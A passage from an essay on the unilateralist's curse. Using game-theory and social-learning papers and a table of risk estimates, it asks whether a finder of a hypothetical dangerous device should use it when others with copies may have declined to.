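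Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study how far such fears can spread. In their model, two countries deciding whether to arm are almost certainly in a stag hunt, but each has a small chance of wanting the weapons whatever the other does. Under some conditions this small chance makes an arms race certain. But if the chance is small enough, non-binding talks can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero.

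This is encouraging for like-minded finders, who can honestly say that they would rather nobody used the device, but they may still need to clear up several doubts. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish between uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, mistakes in observing its actions, and uncertainty about its beliefs. A finder who promises restraint while visibly building a power supply for the device has addressed only some of these doubts.

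### What other people's restraint shows

A device may be unused because others examined it and decided against using it, or because nobody else had the chance. *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012) models this with investors who arrive at random times and can see when earlier investors bought, but not when others declined. The longer nobody buys, the more likely it is that somebody had the chance and declined.

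Suppose a finder's own test has passed, and four other people may have had copies of the device. Anyone who did would have run the same kind of test and used the device after a pass. Nobody has used it. The finder's estimate of the risk then depends on how likely it is that each of them had a copy:

| Chance that each of the four had a copy | Risk after one's own pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
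| 50% | 8.0% |
| 75% | 28% |
| 100% | 85% |

The finder should still use the device in the first three cases, but not in the last two. If it knows for certain who had a copy, two refusals raise the risk to about 22%, which is enough to change its decision.

These figures assume that the others would have acted on a good result. People who obey a ban or follow the principle of conformity may hold back even after a good result, so their restraint is much weaker evidence of what they found. Herrera and Hörner mention a model by Chamley and Gale in which people delay, hoping others will go first and reveal what they know. And if a second person held back only because the first did, their two refusals are no more informative than one.

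A device that has spent a century in a museum, where dozens of curators could have switched it on, therefore gives more reason for caution than one a diver found last week. But the curators' decision to leave it off is evidence of danger only if some of them knew it was a device.
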